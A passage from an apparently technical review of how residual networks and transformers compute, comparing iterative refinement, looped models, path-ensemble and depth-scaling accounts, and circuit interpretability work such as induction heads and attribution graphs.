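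Their last experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model carried out the same process in smaller steps. Refinement would produce this pattern, but so could two models that run the same circuits in the same order. Because each pair of layers has its own map, the result doesn't show whether layers within one model share coordinates. The experiment also covered only one pair of models.

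### Looped models as a direct test

An ordinary network runs each layer only once, so we can't see whether a layer's updates would shrink with repetition. Looped models let us observe this because they pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. If each pass refines the same estimate, the updates should shrink until the stream reaches a fixed point, where another pass leaves it unchanged.

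*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) tracks the states of four looped models, using the state after 128 passes as an approximate endpoint. The states of Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping settled quickly, but Ouro's kept drifting.

Even in the models that settle, the layers inside the block keep changing the state. Suppose a block has two layers acting on one number, where layer A halves it and adds 3, and layer B halves it. Starting from 10, the value after each full pass is 4, then 2.5, then 2.125, approaching 2, while the output of layer A approaches 4. Even at the block's fixed point, the number moves from 2 to 4 and back within each pass. Blayney and colleagues found cycles of this kind, with a separate fixed point for each layer. In most of the models, one pass also reproduced the sequence of attention patterns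 found across the full depth of a comparable ordinary model. Refinement in these models therefore happens across passes, while the layers within a pass perform different functions.

Convergence isn't improvement, either. Most designs that feed the original input back in at every pass reached fixed points even with random weights, and an untrained model has no good estimate to converge on. The reason is partly visible in the linear part of the update,

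x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · e + nonlinear terms

where e is the input. The spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, sets how fast the linear part forgets its starting state. In the converted Llama it is 0.48, so five passes would leave about 2.5%. Without the repeated input, A is the identity and this part forgets nothing. An ordinary transformer also has an identity path and no repeated input, so it lacks this built-in pull towards a fixed point.

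Blayney and colleagues set the radius directly in small Parcae-style models. With a low radius, prediction quality stayed steady far beyond the 16 passes used in training. With a radius of 1, the stream kept growing and predictions got worse. Better evidence of improvement comes from Huginn, where a linear probe's accuracy on science questions rose over about ten passes and then levelled off. Tokens in Huginn vary in how many passes they take to settle, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that this number is only weakly related to a token's position.

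Other looped models oscillate as they approach a solution. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied two puzzle solvers, one whose state alternates around the solution and one whose state spirals towards it. Removing the oscillating component once, near the solution, made the state settle sooner without changing the answer. But in the alternating model, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised reduced performance. So oscillation that looks wasteful can be part of how a model reaches its estimate.

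Equally accurate models can have different kinds of motion. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained ten tiny networks that differed only in their initial weights, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on a simple decision task. As the evidence against a decision grew, the fixed point for that decision disappeared in five networks. In one network, the fixed point survived but became unstable, and the state kept moving within a bounded region without settling. The other four networks showed neither behavior.

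A shared rule can still be enough for some tasks. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained a single looped layer to make predictions from tables of data. It performed about as well as a six-layer model with five times as many parameters.

### Repeating layers without retraining

The same test works on ordinary models if a researcher simply runs some layers again. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tried every range of layers in Gemma 2 2B, running each three times, on a test of pronoun resolution called WinoGrande. Every choice lowered accuracy, in some cases nearly to chance. Taken at face value, this contradicts refinement, but repetition also gives later layers a stream unlike any they met in training. To limit this, they averaged the state from the normal run with the states from the repeats:

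averaged state after t repeats = [h(0) + h(1) + … + h(t)] / (t + 1)

The best ranges lay at roughly 40–60% of the depth. With them, averaging gave these accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.75 → 69.53 | 76.16 → 76.64 |
| ARC Easy | 80.30 → 80.01 | 77.69 → 77.31 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.82 → 53.41 | 59.73 → 59.64 |
| GSM8K | 25.02 → 26.00 | not reported |
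| HellaSwag | 74.51 → 74.70 | 82.14 → 82.30 |
| MMLU | 53.93 → 54.49 | 34.50 → 33.95 |

Every change is smaller than the stated error of a single score, and Lys and colleagues chose the ranges using WinoGrande itself. However, the runs share the same questions, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive than those errors suggest. In Gemma 2 2B, repeating layers did better than adding random noise of the same size on all six benchmarks. Together, these results give some evidence for a small benefit in Gemma but little for one in Llama.

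Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, got larger gains, up to 2.64 percentage points on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their method is really a test of smooth flow. They treat a group of layers g as one Euler step and replace it with K smaller ones:

x ← x + (1/K) · (g(x) − x)

The smaller steps are meant to reach the same endpoint more accurately, whereas repeating the full step continues past it. A more accurate solution of the ODE may not give a better prediction, because training fitted the remaining layers to the output of the single step. In Chen and colleagues' toy network, the error was 0.015 with the original step, 0.36 with two half-steps and 2.88 with two full steps. Their main method for language models blends the small steps with the original output, which may be why it works better.

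In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a loop to Qwen3-8B that increased the computation per token by 25%. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, but neither gain was statistically significant. They also compared models trained with loops to identically trained models without them. The loop raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3% at 0.8 billion parameters but didn't help at 4 or 9 billion. A fixed loop may be too crude, since the method in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) corrects some errors by choosing which layers to skip or repeat for each input.

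### Layers that erase and layers that turn the stream

The erasing layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B can fit with refinement, because removing a wrong answer improves an estimate as much as adding a right one. Suppose a layer removes half of whatever "Paris" component it finds. Running it repeatedly takes the component from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, as refinement predicts. If the layer instead subtracts a fixed amount of 1, the component goes from 1 to 0 to −1, and the second run makes the estimate worse. A negative cosine is consistent with either behavior. It also doesn't show whether the layer removed a mistake or information about the input that later layers no longer need. Measuring the update against the loss gradient, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did, would at least show whether the erasure helps the current prediction.

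Rotation can be compatible with iterative refinement. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobian come in complex pairs, each of which describes a plane in which the layer rotates small changes. A pair such as 0.98 ± 0.1i rotates them by about 6 degrees and shrinks them by 1.5%, so applying it repeatedly would make them spiral inward. The 98% is also close to what chance would give. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, has about 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% are in complex pairs.

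Liu and colleagues measured turns of nearly 90 degrees in the first and last layers of Pythia models, and these are harder to reconcile with the account. A turn that large means the update either cancels most of the old vector or is many times longer than it. In both cases little of the old direction remains, so these layers can't be making small corrections in fixed coordinates.

Experiments that repeat layers also show a boundary near the start of the network. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B improves accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, but that accuracy collapses when a repeated or skipped block contains layers from both sides of layer 6. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that looping all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B lowered average accuracy by 27.7 points, while looping only the middle four raised it by 0.55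 points. Looping all the layers sends a largely finished state back into layers trained on embeddings.

A large turn near the output may change only the coordinates of the estimate. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found this in table-prediction models by training a separate decoder for each layer. Early states predicted well through their own decoders but much worse through the final decoder. If the last layers of a language model do the same, the stream after layer 20 could already favour "Rome" even though applying the final unembedding to it gives "Paris" the higher score.

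## Ensembles of short paths

On the iterative refinement account, a trained residual network can often work without one of its layers because the other layers make similar corrections to the same estimate. On the path ensemble account, the network is robust because a signal can pass through each layer or skip it. This gives a deep network a huge number of routes from input to output, many of which remain when one layer is removed.

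### Eight paths through three blocks

Take three linear blocks, each of which multiplies the stream by a matrix and adds the result to the stream. Then

h(3) = (I + A2)(I + A1)(I + A0) · h(0)

and multiplying out gives eight terms:

| Blocks on the path | Terms |
|---|---|
| None | h(0) |
| One | A0·h(0), A1·h(0), A2·h(0) |
| Two | A1A0·h(0), A2A0·h(0), A2A1·h(0) |
| Three | A2A1A0·h(0) |

Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks have 2^n. If the blocks are linear, the expansion is exact, and computing each path separately and adding the results gives the network's output.

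Nonlinear blocks don't split in this way. Suppose the second block squares its input, and that h(0) and the first block's update both equal 1. The second block produces (1 + 1)² = 4, but evaluating its two incoming paths separately gives 1 + 1 = 2. The missing 2 is twice the product of the two inputs and belongs to neither path. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) use truncated Taylor series to rewrite nonlinear networks as a sum of path terms plus a remainder. The remainder need not vanish as the series gets longer, although it was sometimes small in their experiments on language models.

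Even in a nonlinear network, the derivative expands exactly into a sum over paths, because it is a product of layer Jacobians, which are matrices. The product (I + R2)(I + R1)(I + R0) has eight terms like those in the table. So "path" has an exact meaning for small changes to the stream and for the training gradient, but not for the output. Each R still depends on the point where it was computed, which earlier blocks helped determine.

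### Long paths are common, but short ones can dominate

A 32-layer transformer has 64 sublayers and therefore 2^64 paths, if we look at a single token position. The number of paths that enter exactly k sublayers is the binomial coefficient C(64, k), which peaks at k = 32. But paths don't all carry the same weight. If each sublayer multiplies a signal by a gain of 0.1, the total weight of all paths of length k is

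C(64, k) · 0.1^k

Dividing this by its sum gives a binomial distribution in which a path enters each sublayer with probability 0.1/1.1. The weighted mean path length is therefore 64 × 0.1/1.1, or about 5.8. The paths of length 32 together carry less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the weight.

The mean path length depends heavily on the gain. It is about 21 at a gain of 0.5 and 32 at a gain of 1. The calculation also assumes that the paths' contributions point in the same direction. If their directions are independent, their squared magnitudes add instead, and the mean at a gain of 0.1 falls to 64 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.6.

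Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured this weighting in untrained networks of 48 feedforward blocks with no attention. Short paths dominated the Jacobian, and making the updates smaller relative to the skip connection shifted the weight towards even shorter ones. Under pre-norm, the updates shrink relative to the skip connection with depth, so deep layers behave more like an ensemble. Everett describes a trade-off in which signals that pass through many blocks lose rank, meaning they span fewer directions, but layers could not build on each other if signals only went around the blocks. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) found that attention loses rank too, with paths through many attention layers converging towards rank one, and that attention networks rely on short paths to avoid this.

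Trained transformers may have gains much larger than 0.1. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements of Llama 3.1 8B imply that the update's Jacobian R is about 3.6 times the size of the identity matrix in early layers and 0.6 times in late ones, assuming R is roughly perpendicular to the identity. A few strongly amplified directions could inflate these figures, and the figures describe whole layers rather than sublayers. Even so, they are a reason not to assume long paths are negligible in that model.

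### Deleting and reordering blocks in image classifiers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed the path view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* and tested it on a 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual blocks. Deleting any one block had no noticeable effect on performance unless the block reduced the image's resolution, in which case the effect was modest. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance, because that network has only one path.

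They then deleted several blocks at random and, in a separate test, swapped random pairs of blocks. Error rose smoothly in both cases, as it does when an ordinary ensemble loses members. The damage could still be large. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance.

Deletion removes long paths more often than short ones. If d of n blocks go, the share of paths of length x that survive is

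C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, this is 34% for paths of length 5, 8% for length 11 and 1.5% for length 17.

To find out which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network and then sent the gradient back along single paths. For a path of length k, the gradient passed through k randomly chosen blocks and skipped the rest. Its size at the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. They multiplied the average size for each length by the number of paths of that length to get the length's total contribution. Nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of the paths. A mean length of 11 blocks out of 54 corresponds to a gain of about 0.26 in the formula above. Like that formula, this calculation ignores any cancellation between paths whose contributions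 point in different directions.

A retraining experiment supports the conclusion. Veit and colleagues trained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% for ordinary training. So this network could learn the task without long paths, though an ordinarily trained network may still use them.

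### Why the paths are not independent members

An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, and the average improves on the members because their mistakes differ. The paths of a residual network don't fit this description, and Veit and colleagues themselves say that such networks are not strict ensembles. The 2^54 paths of their classifier share the weights of 54 blocks, and each block lies on half of the paths. The paths also start from the same input, and training adjusts them together to reduce one loss, so they are not 2^54 independent estimates.

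Each deletion of a layer also makes the result slightly worse when layers refine a single estimate, so a smooth decline isn't specific to ensembles either. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites the results of Veit and colleagues as strong support for the view of Greff and colleagues that neighbouring layers hold similar representations.

A more direct test is to build a network in which long paths can't exist. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, put several residual functions side by side in each block. The functions in a block all receive the same input, so none of them can use another's output until the next block. All four networks below have about 1.7 million parameters:

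| Network | Functions per block | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, original design | 1 | 6.61% |
| 110 layers, pre-activation design | 1 | 6.37% |
| 14 layers | 10 | 6.42% |
| 8 layers | 23 | 7.37% |

Reducing the depth from 110 layers to 14 barely increased the error. But in a pair of smaller networks, the one with 8 layers and four functions per block had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer network. So this task requires some composition, but far less than 110 layers allow. The comparison shows what shallow networks can learn, but not how the 110-layer network works.

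### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text).

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. Either change did little harm in the middle layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread thinly over many tokens, so Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though GPT-2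 models mostly kept their predictions.

Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The path expansion suggests why. For small changes, the normal order of two layers gives

I + R0 + R1 + R1R0

and the swapped order gives

I + R0 + R1 + R0R1

Swapping the two layers changes only the path through both, R1R0. Deleting the first layer removes that path and the shorter path R0. The expansion treats the R matrices as fixed, which is only an approximation because each layer receives a different input after the swap.

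Removing a layer may also have little effect because later layers compensate for it, which Lad and colleagues suggest is partly why the models are robust. In that case, the removed layer is not independent of the layers that compensate for it.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered larger groups of middle layers, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and in BERT-Large. Five of their changes, from least to most damaging, were putting the layers in random order, reversing them, running them in parallel, skipping them, and replacing them all with copies of the central layer, which was by far the worst. The middle layers can thus process each other's outputs in an order they weren't trained in, but they aren't interchangeable.

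Running layers in parallel comes closest of these to testing the path account. Every middle layer receives the same stream, so no path can pass through more than one of them. Performance declined gradually on most benchmarks but fell much more sharply on the maths problems of GSM8K. Long paths seem to matter more for tasks with several steps.

However, Sun and colleagues averaged the parallel outputs instead of adding the updates, so with ten layers the stream receives only a tenth of the summed update. Feeding the averaged output back through the same parallel layers several times improved results, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. We would expect this if the extra passes mainly made up for the averaging, but they also let layers use each other's outputs again.

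Order matters more in some other transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) shuffled the layers of a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.0%. The trained order was better on 58 of 60 datasets. Reversing the layers gave 68.2%.

Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages to explain why the ends of a language model are more sensitive than the middle:

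| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention falls mostly on the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes for a word's meaning in context work best in middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about halfway |
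| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower tokens' scores become common near the end |

Only the third stage is an ensemble in the usual sense. Lad and colleagues trained probes on neurons from GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Groups of token-promoting neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. But a probe learns its own weights for the neurons, so this result shows that the neurons carry complementary information, not that the model averages them. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may go through the stages differently.

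### Three ways to use more layers

If layers work as an ensemble, adding more of them should reduce the loss at a predictable rate. Liu and colleagues use this idea to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | What extra layers provide | Predicted depth-limited loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Higher levels of abstraction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Smaller steps along a smooth path | 1/L³ in the typical case |
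| Ensemble averaging | More noisy estimates of the same total change | 1/L in the typical case |

Procedural assembly is the smooth flow of an ODE. For ensemble averaging, suppose the stream needs a total change T, and each of L layers supplies 1/L of its own estimate, T + ε(l). The estimates have independent errors with mean zero and variance σ². After the last layer,

error = [ε(0) + ε(1) + … + ε(L−1)] / L

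mean squared error = (1/L²) · Lσ² = σ²/L

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, because its slope there is zero. The part of the loss due to limited depth is therefore proportional to 1/L, and doubling the number of layers halves it.

On a smooth path, the error of each step is of order 1/L². If these errors are independent, L of them add up to about √L · 1/L², or L^(−3/2), and squaring gives a loss of order 1/L³. If they all point the same way, the total is L · 1/L² = 1/L and the loss is of order 1/L².

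Liu and colleagues first tested for compositional assembly by measuring how far each layer turns the residual stream. If layers built up levels of abstraction, simple inputs should need fewer layers and stop changing early. But in Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens kept turning by about 26 degrees at each middle layer. The other 0.4% stopped early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Under compositional assembly, a deeper model should also reproduce a shallower model's early layers and then add new ones. Deeper Pythia models don't fit this, because their middle layers turn the stream by smaller angles. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly, except that OPT's last layer did not make a large turn.

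This is good evidence that extra layers make the middle of the network finer-grained, but weaker evidence that the middle layers do the same work, because two layers can turn the residual stream by the same angle while writing different features. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates doesn't show that the layers do the same work either.

To estimate the exponent, Liu and colleagues fitted published losses from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that Google DeepMind trained at many sizes. They assumed that width m, depth L and the number of training tokens D each contribute a separate term:

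loss = c₁/m^a + c₂/L^b + c₃/D^d + constant

The fit used the 203 points that remained after excluding the 40 with the highest loss, and it gave a depth exponent b of 1.2 ± 0.3. Counting only the layers between the first and the last changed b to 1.1 ± 0.2, which fits the idea that the two end layers do something different. An exponent of 3 is far outside these ranges, but 0.8 and 1.5 are not. Resampling the data gave 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger standard error of the main fit.

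Liu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to test whether the regimes produce different exponents. They generated data with a random 128-block "teacher" network and trained "student" networks of 6 to 48 blocks to match its output distributions. The teacher's stream followed a smooth path when all its blocks had the same weights, and a path resembling a random walk when the weights were independent.

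With smooth teachers, the students' exponent rose from near 1 early in training to about 3 after convergence, while with independent teachers it stayed near 1. The researchers also gave the students a more accurate integration scheme, which should help only if there is a smooth path to follow. This scheme raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers, somewhat below the predicted 5, and left it near 1 for independent ones.

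The exponent near 1 for half-trained students is a problem for the argument, because a language model that has not converged could produce the same exponent on a smooth path. Convergence was especially slow when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, as next-token distributions often are. Liu and colleagues reply that their formula isolates the loss that remains after training, and that its data term absorbs the effects of incomplete training. Their reply depends on the terms being separate, which the fit assumes.

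### What else could produce a 1/L loss

The loss formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, but it is proposed rather than derived from theory. Deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, which makes the contributions of depth and width hard to separate. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted Chinchilla and Pythia with the depth exponent fixed at 1. The fits were good, but they don't test the exponent because it was fixed in advance. They describe the Pythia evidence on width and depth as less conclusive because the models span a limited range of sizes. On their account, depth is responsible for only a sixth of the reducible loss when a model makes the best use of its training compute.

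Nor does an exponent of 1 require fully independent errors. If each pair of layers has errors with correlation ρ, the mean squared error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/L]

If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.1, going from 32 to 64 layers lowers the variance of their average only from 0.128σ² to 0.114σ². A fit would still find a 1/L term, because the shared part, ρσ², would be included in the constant. The scaling result is therefore compatible with paths sharing weights and inputs, but this sharing limits how much an ensemble can gain from more layers.

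*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact split of this kind for a small attention model trained to find the two context items most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary softmax attention, the loss was a shared error plus a term that fell roughly as 1/L, whatever the statistics of the data. However, every layer in the main version read from the same unchanging context, so the layers were parallel predictors by design. A version in which layers also updated the context showed similar signs of 1/L scaling, but Peng and colleagues don't yet have a clear theory for it.

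The same work describes a quite different source of power laws. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the model learned strong patterns in the data within a few layers and weak ones only with many more. The error for each pattern can shrink exponentially with depth, yet the total can follow a power law because the rates differ. For example, if the squared error for a pattern with rate x shrinks as (1 − x)^(2L), and the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

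1/(2L + 1)

Here, iterative refinement produces inverse-depth scaling without any averaging of independent errors. In the linear-attention model, the exponent depends on the data, so it would equal 1 only for some datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar movements of the residual stream.

They are also consistent with a weaker form of composition, in which layers form functional groups. Suppose a 30-layer model has three groups of ten layers, and the layers in each group average out their errors before the next group uses the result. Doubling the depth to 60 layers, with 20 in each group, halves the squared error from each group. The loss therefore still falls as 1/L with depth L, even though the groups must run in order.

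To look for such groups, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then patched in single residual-stream vectors from the run without noise. Patches at the name's tokens restored the answer when applied in an earlier group of layers, and patches at "downtown" restored it in a later group. The smaller Pythia models rarely predicted "Seattle" even without the noise, so the result comes from one prompt in one model.

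Liu and colleagues interpret the broad range of effective layers as a sign of redundancy within each group. But the skip connection carries information forward, so a patch could work across many layers even if only one of them had written the answer. Layer-skipping results for Qwen3-8B fit the idea of groups better. Besides the boundary at layer 6, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports one at layer 25, after which layers become similar to each other and skipping them is roughly neutral instead of harmful.

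## Circuits that depend on specific components

If groups of layers have to run in a fixed order, the later groups presumably need something that the earlier ones wrote. The circuit account specifies what they need, and which components write and use it. A circuit for a behaviour is a set of particular components, such as attention heads or MLP neurons, in which later ones use what earlier ones added to the residual stream. Their order therefore matters, and removing one component should cause a specific failure, not just a slightly worse prediction. In the Italy example, an early component might write "Italy" at the last position, and a later one might promote "Rome" when both "Italy" and "capital" are present. Without the early component, the later one has no country to use, and the model might name a different capital.

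The circuit account expands the computation into paths, as the path ensemble account does, but adds that a few of the paths produce most of the behaviour. Suppose 10,000 paths contribute a total of 5 to the margin for "Rome". If 20 of them contribute 4.5, and the same 20 matter for other countries, that is good evidence of a circuit. If the largest 20 contribute only 0.1, there is no small circuit, at least among components of that kind.

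Several results would count against a proposed circuit. The later component might behave the same way after the earlier one is removed. Replacing "Italy" with "France" in the middle of the network might leave the answer at "Rome". Removing randomly chosen components of similar size might do as much damage as removing the proposed circuit's components. Other components can compensate for a missing one, so it helps to measure the later component's activity as well as the answer. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research. Claims about circuits can meet that standard if researchers state the expected failure in advance.

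### Reading, writing and composition

Elhage and colleagues describe how one component can depend on another when both only add to the same stream. A component reads by multiplying the stream by an input matrix. It writes by multiplying its result by an output matrix and adding the product to the stream. Multiplying the later component's input matrix by the earlier one's output matrix gives the "virtual weights" that connect them, however many layers apart they are. If the earlier component writes only along (1, 0) and the later one reads only along (0, 1), the product is zero and they don't interact directly. An attention head typically works in a space between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the stream, so many heads can work in separate subspaces. Two neighbouring layers may therefore be independent even when two distant ones are not.

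A component's output stays in the stream until another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that clear space by writing the negative of what they read. Such components would contribute to the negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues measured in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much the head attends to each position, and the head then moves a weighted average of the values. An earlier head can change any of these inputs, and Elhage and colleagues name the cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. They measure K-composition between two heads as

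‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV determines what the earlier head writes, W_QK determines how the later head matches queries to keys, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

### An induction head needs an earlier head

Induction heads are the standard example of composition. They continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which should continue with "Sally". In the simplest version, this takes two steps:

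1. At the position of "Sally", a previous-token head in an early layer writes that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key "preceded by Aunt". The head attends to "Sally" and raises its score.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model that had attention but no MLPs. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. In the corrected version of their diagram, the induction heads rely on one first-layer head, and two of them also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram showed all the composition coming from the single first-layer head, partly because of a software bug.

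Suppose the match gives "Sally" an attention score of 8, and 100 other positions score 0. The softmax then puts 97% of the attention on "Sally". Without the previous-token head, the induction head still runs, but it lacks the information it needs to pick out "Sally", which now also scores 0 and gets about 1% of the attention.

A layer Jacobian would greatly underestimate this dependence. At a score of 8, the attention on "Sally" changes by only about 3 percentage points per unit of score, because it is already close to 100%. Extrapolating from that slope suggests that removing all 8 units would lower the attention by 25 points, but it actually falls by 96. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods can miss the role of the preceding token for this reason.

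Counting paths can also miss a circuit's dependence on a specific component. If attention patterns are held fixed and normalisation is ignored, the output of an attention-only model is linear in its input tokens and can be written exactly as a sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues removed the paths that carry information through two heads in turn and found only a small effect on the loss. This test misses the induction head's dependence on the earlier head, which runs through the induction head's attention pattern, because it holds that pattern fixed. The model therefore looks more like an ensemble of short paths than it is.

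### Recalling a state and then its capital

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

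Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, and a few hundred are active at a typical token. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then built an attribution graph, which shows the active features for a single prompt and their effects on one another. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

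Grouping related features by hand showed that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features for saying a capital. Both sets of activated features then promoted "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model, and the model failed in the specific ways the circuit account predicts. Setting the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value weakened the "Texas" features but left those for saying a capital mostly unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that were not capitals.

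The most informative test replaced the intermediate concept. Lindsey and colleagues identified the "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state. If the network were an ensemble of weakly related paths, there would be no reason to expect one change in the middle of it to produce the right capital of a state that the prompt never mentions.

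Still, the interventions were strong, and Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the method in a companion paper, typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The swaps therefore show that these features can control the answer, but are less reliable evidence of how much the features contribute at normal strength. "Texas" may also not be strictly necessary because of the shortcut, unlike the previous-token head in the induction circuit.

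*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) later applied similar methods to a larger set of prompts, 100 two-step capital questions, half with a US state as the intermediate concept and half with a country. An automated pipeline found a feature group for the intermediate concept in 97 of them. The probability of the correct answer rose when the group's activity was doubled and fell when it was set to zero.

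In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), swaps between US states in the open model Gemma 2 succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs, far more often than chance could explain.

Evidence also suggests that few of the features matter much. *ADAG* (2026) intervened on each feature group in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the Dallas question. Many of the interventions hardly affected the output, and several left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or more. Intervening on a group related to capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", at 93%. Intervening on a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%.

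State capitals may be an unusually easy case. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that in earlier work, models struggled with two-step questions when they could not write out their reasoning.

### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder's reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, where the error was about 11.5%, replacing the MLPs with the transcoder left the predicted next token unchanged for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with under 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

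Two scores measure the gaps in a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient and counts every important feature whose inputs are mostly explained. One example graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. For the Dallas prompt, the field's best-known example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* sorted 458 of 1,182 features in Gemma 2 into eight groups. The resulting graph scored 0.53 on replacement and 0.83 on completeness, so only about half of the influence on "Austin" was fully explained.

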